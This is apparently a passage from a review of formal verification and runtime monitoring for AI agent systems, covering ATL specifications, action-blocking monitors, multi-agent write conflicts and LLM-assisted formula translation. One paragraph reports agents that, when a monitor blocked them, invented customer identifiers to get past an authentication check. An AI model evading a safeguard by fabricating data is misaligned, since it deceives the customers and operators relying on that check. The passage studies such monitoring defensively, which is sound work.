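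Dantas and colleagues compared which dangers seven verification and enforcement systems cover. Most cover the order of actions and the safe use of tools. Only one, AgentProof, covers risks between agents, such as collusion, and only in part. It checks workflow graphs before they run. In a test on 18 workflows, 55% broke a rule requiring a human checkpoint.

The absence of ATL from the review is weaker evidence than it looks, because none of the eight main search strings contained "ATL", "strategic", "coalition" or "game", while one contained "temporal logic" and another "LTL". But the same strings did find a paper on ATL when the authors repeated the search in September. That paper had appeared a month after the first search closed. The repeated search also found ten older studies that the first had missed, so the 38 are a sample of the field. Still, if many people were writing strategic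 requirements for AI agents, the sample would probably include at least one example.

Many teams also write no formal requirements, often relying on a fixed workflow and tests instead of a logic such as ATL. Dantas and colleagues describe two recent multi-agent systems outside their sample, one for disaster response and one for monitoring wildfires. Both rely on a fixed order of execution, restricted output formats and testing.

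### What happens after a monitor says no

Runtime monitoring is the most mature technique in the review. AgentSpec lets engineers write rules for blocking actions. It prevented over 90% of unsafe executions by coding agents and took milliseconds per rule. Agent-C intervenes while a model is generating its actions, steering it away from those that would break a temporal rule. It raised GPT-5's compliance from 83.7% to 100% and the share of tasks completed from 66.1% to 70.6%. But Dantas and colleagues find that such monitors' guarantees cover only single steps or short sequences of steps.

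Sah and colleagues used a monitor to block unsafe actions by two small open-weight models in simulated customer service. The monitor stopped up to 94% of the unsafe actions, yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. When the monitor blocked one approach, the agents tried others, often inventing customer identifiers to get past the authentication check. Many got stuck repeating failed attempts. Nobody has replicated the exact figures, and larger models may behave differently.

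In the language of game structures, the monitor deletes some of the agent's moves, and two questions then matter. The first is whether the remaining moves still allow the agent to do harm. The second is whether they allow it to finish safely:

⟨⟨agent⟩⟩F harm and ⟨⟨agent⟩⟩(¬harm U done).

A company wants the first formula to be false and the second to be true. If only the agent makes choices, these are the CTL formulas EF harm and E(¬harm U done). In customer service, the customer makes choices too. The agent shouldn't be able to cause harm even with the customer's help, so the first formula's coalition should include the customer. If the agent can't finish without an account number that only the customer knows, the second formula's coalition should include the customer too. Both coalitions then contain every player, so CTL is enough again. ATL adds something only if a third party, such as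 another company's booking agent, could interfere.

### Accidents without opponents

Khan (2026), in *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies*, considers and rejects strategic operators for a different kind of requirement. For example, one agent reads that a trip starts on 14 June and spends several seconds drafting a flight reservation. Meanwhile, another agent changes the date to 21 June. The first agent then books a flight for the old date, even though each agent did its job. Khan formalizes this and three related problems as conditions on a finished history of reads and writes, and builds detectors with computer-checked proofs that the detectors report exactly these problems.

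Khan had four agents add their next steps to a shared plan in Letta, a system that gives agents a common memory. Over six rounds, later writes silently overwrote 18 of the 24 additions.

Khan explains that these problems are "not naturally expressed as epistemic or strategic modalities". This is right for detection, because whether a write was lost depends on what happened, not on what an agent could have done. Khan also assumes that the agents are not hostile, which removes the usual reason for reasoning about opponents.

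The remedies bring the strategic question back, though. One of them makes an agent discard its work and start again if the data it read have changed. A slow agent could then lose to faster ones forever. Locking the data prevents this particular problem, but another agent might never release the lock. Whether agent a can always get its change through is

AG ⟨⟨a⟩⟩F written,

which is the requirement that no Gigamax processor should ever be permanently locked out of a memory cell. Khan's proofs show that the remedies prevent the anomalies and leave open whether every agent eventually makes progress. With a fair scheduler and known programs, an engineer could prove that as a rule on runs. With agents from several companies, it would have to hold whatever the others do.

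### Language models as assistants to the model checker

In work from 2026 that combines strategic logic with language models, the language model mostly helps people use the logic. In *Translating Natural Language to Strategic Temporal Specifications via LLMs*, Aruta, Improta and colleagues (2026) use language models to translate English into ATL and ATL\*. Two experts wrote 1,100 sentences paired with formulas, about drones, rovers, vending machines and other systems, and the team set aside 218 of the pairs for testing.

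| Model, with examples in the prompt | Accuracy before training on the task | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Coder, 7 billion parameters | 0.463 | 0.844 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, 3.8 billion parameters | 0.417 | 0.818 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.856 | not trained |

A small model that a company can run on its own computers therefore does about as well as a large commercial one. The scores depend on the judge, because two correct formulas may use different names for the same thing. Another language model, Llama-3.3-70B, judged all answers that did not match exactly and agreed with human experts on 81.8% of the cases they checked. When GPT-5.4 was the judge, it scored its own answers at only 0.634, mostly because it rejected harmless name changes.

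Even at 0.85, about one formula in seven is wrong, and the error may be in the most important part. The collection includes the sentence "Every rover can guarantee that it will never enter a hazardous area." This could mean that each rover can keep itself safe alone, or that the rovers can keep themselves safe as a team. The first reading implies the second, since the rovers can all follow their own safe strategies at once, but only the first protects a rover when the others malfunction. The experts counted both readings as correct, and a model had to give both to get credit, but a company would have to choose one.

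A well-formed formula can also fail to express what the user intended. The instructions to the models use ⟨⟨Machine⟩⟩G(paid → printed) to show where the operators go. If the machine can refuse payment, it can satisfy this formula by always refusing and never printing anything, just as Anna could satisfy the published formula for the atomic swap by never depositing. A customer would want AG(paid → ⟨⟨Machine⟩⟩F printed), or simply AG(paid → AF printed). The team has connected its translator to the model checker VITAMIN, which rejects formulas with faulty syntax but can't check whether a formula matches the user's intent.

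In the second project, a language model proposes short strategies for VITAMIN to check. To create the problems, Aruta and colleagues got scenario ideas from another language model, in areas such as access control, logistics and medical operations. Five experts discarded the unsuitable ones and built game structures by hand, including some in which the coalition can't succeed. The team then made more problems from these by changing names and formulas and redirecting transitions. Each problem is small enough for a language model to read in one prompt.

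Both projects make ATL easier to use, the first by helping with the formula and the second by helping with the search for a strategy. Neither starts from an actual requirement for a deployed AI agent, so they provide little evidence of demand for ATL. The engineer must also still write down who can make which moves, which is the hardest job.

### Rare, or just unwritten?

One explanation for this record is that strategic requirements are rare. Most of the 30 properties and most of CaMeLoT's seven rules are about order, response and where data came from, and the same-runs test shows no gap in them. Khan had a good reason to avoid strategic operators. Even where the test shows a gap, adding labels often closes it. Replacing the label "approval requested" with "approved" fixes the approval rule, and naming the cancel button fixes the task lifecycle.

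The other explanation is that engineers write requirements their tools can check. Nikolaou and colleagues mention good tool support when they introduce CTL, although most of their rules didn't need its full expressive power. Dantas and colleagues list ATL with imperfect information as undecidable, without qualification, and describe imperfect information as the realistic case for language-model agents. That could deter an engineer from using ATL if they don't know that the result also requires perfect recall and teammates who see different things. But lack of tools can't be the whole explanation, because tools for ATL have existed for over twenty years, and security researchers used one to find flaws in contract-signing protocols.

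The English descriptions of the formulas support the second explanation more strongly than the formulas do. In these descriptions, the user "can" cancel, a human must approve, and the agents will find a plan if one exists. Each describes what someone is able to do or prevent, but the corresponding formula omits that ability. There are only three cases, but two concern human control, where an omission is most harmful.

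The choice of model probably matters more than the choice of logic. Nikolaou and colleagues check one plan, Allegrini and colleagues describe one host agent, and the two multi-agent studies in the review merge everything into one machine. ATL is useful only when a model has separate players, so its absence from the formulas is unsurprising. The published work is therefore much more informative about systems that one company designs and runs than about agents from several companies that meet in a market.

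An engineer can look for such omissions without learning ATL by imagining that the cancel button, or the power to approve, moves from the user to one of the agents while every state and transition stays the same. If all the requirements in the specification still pass, none of them protects the user's control.
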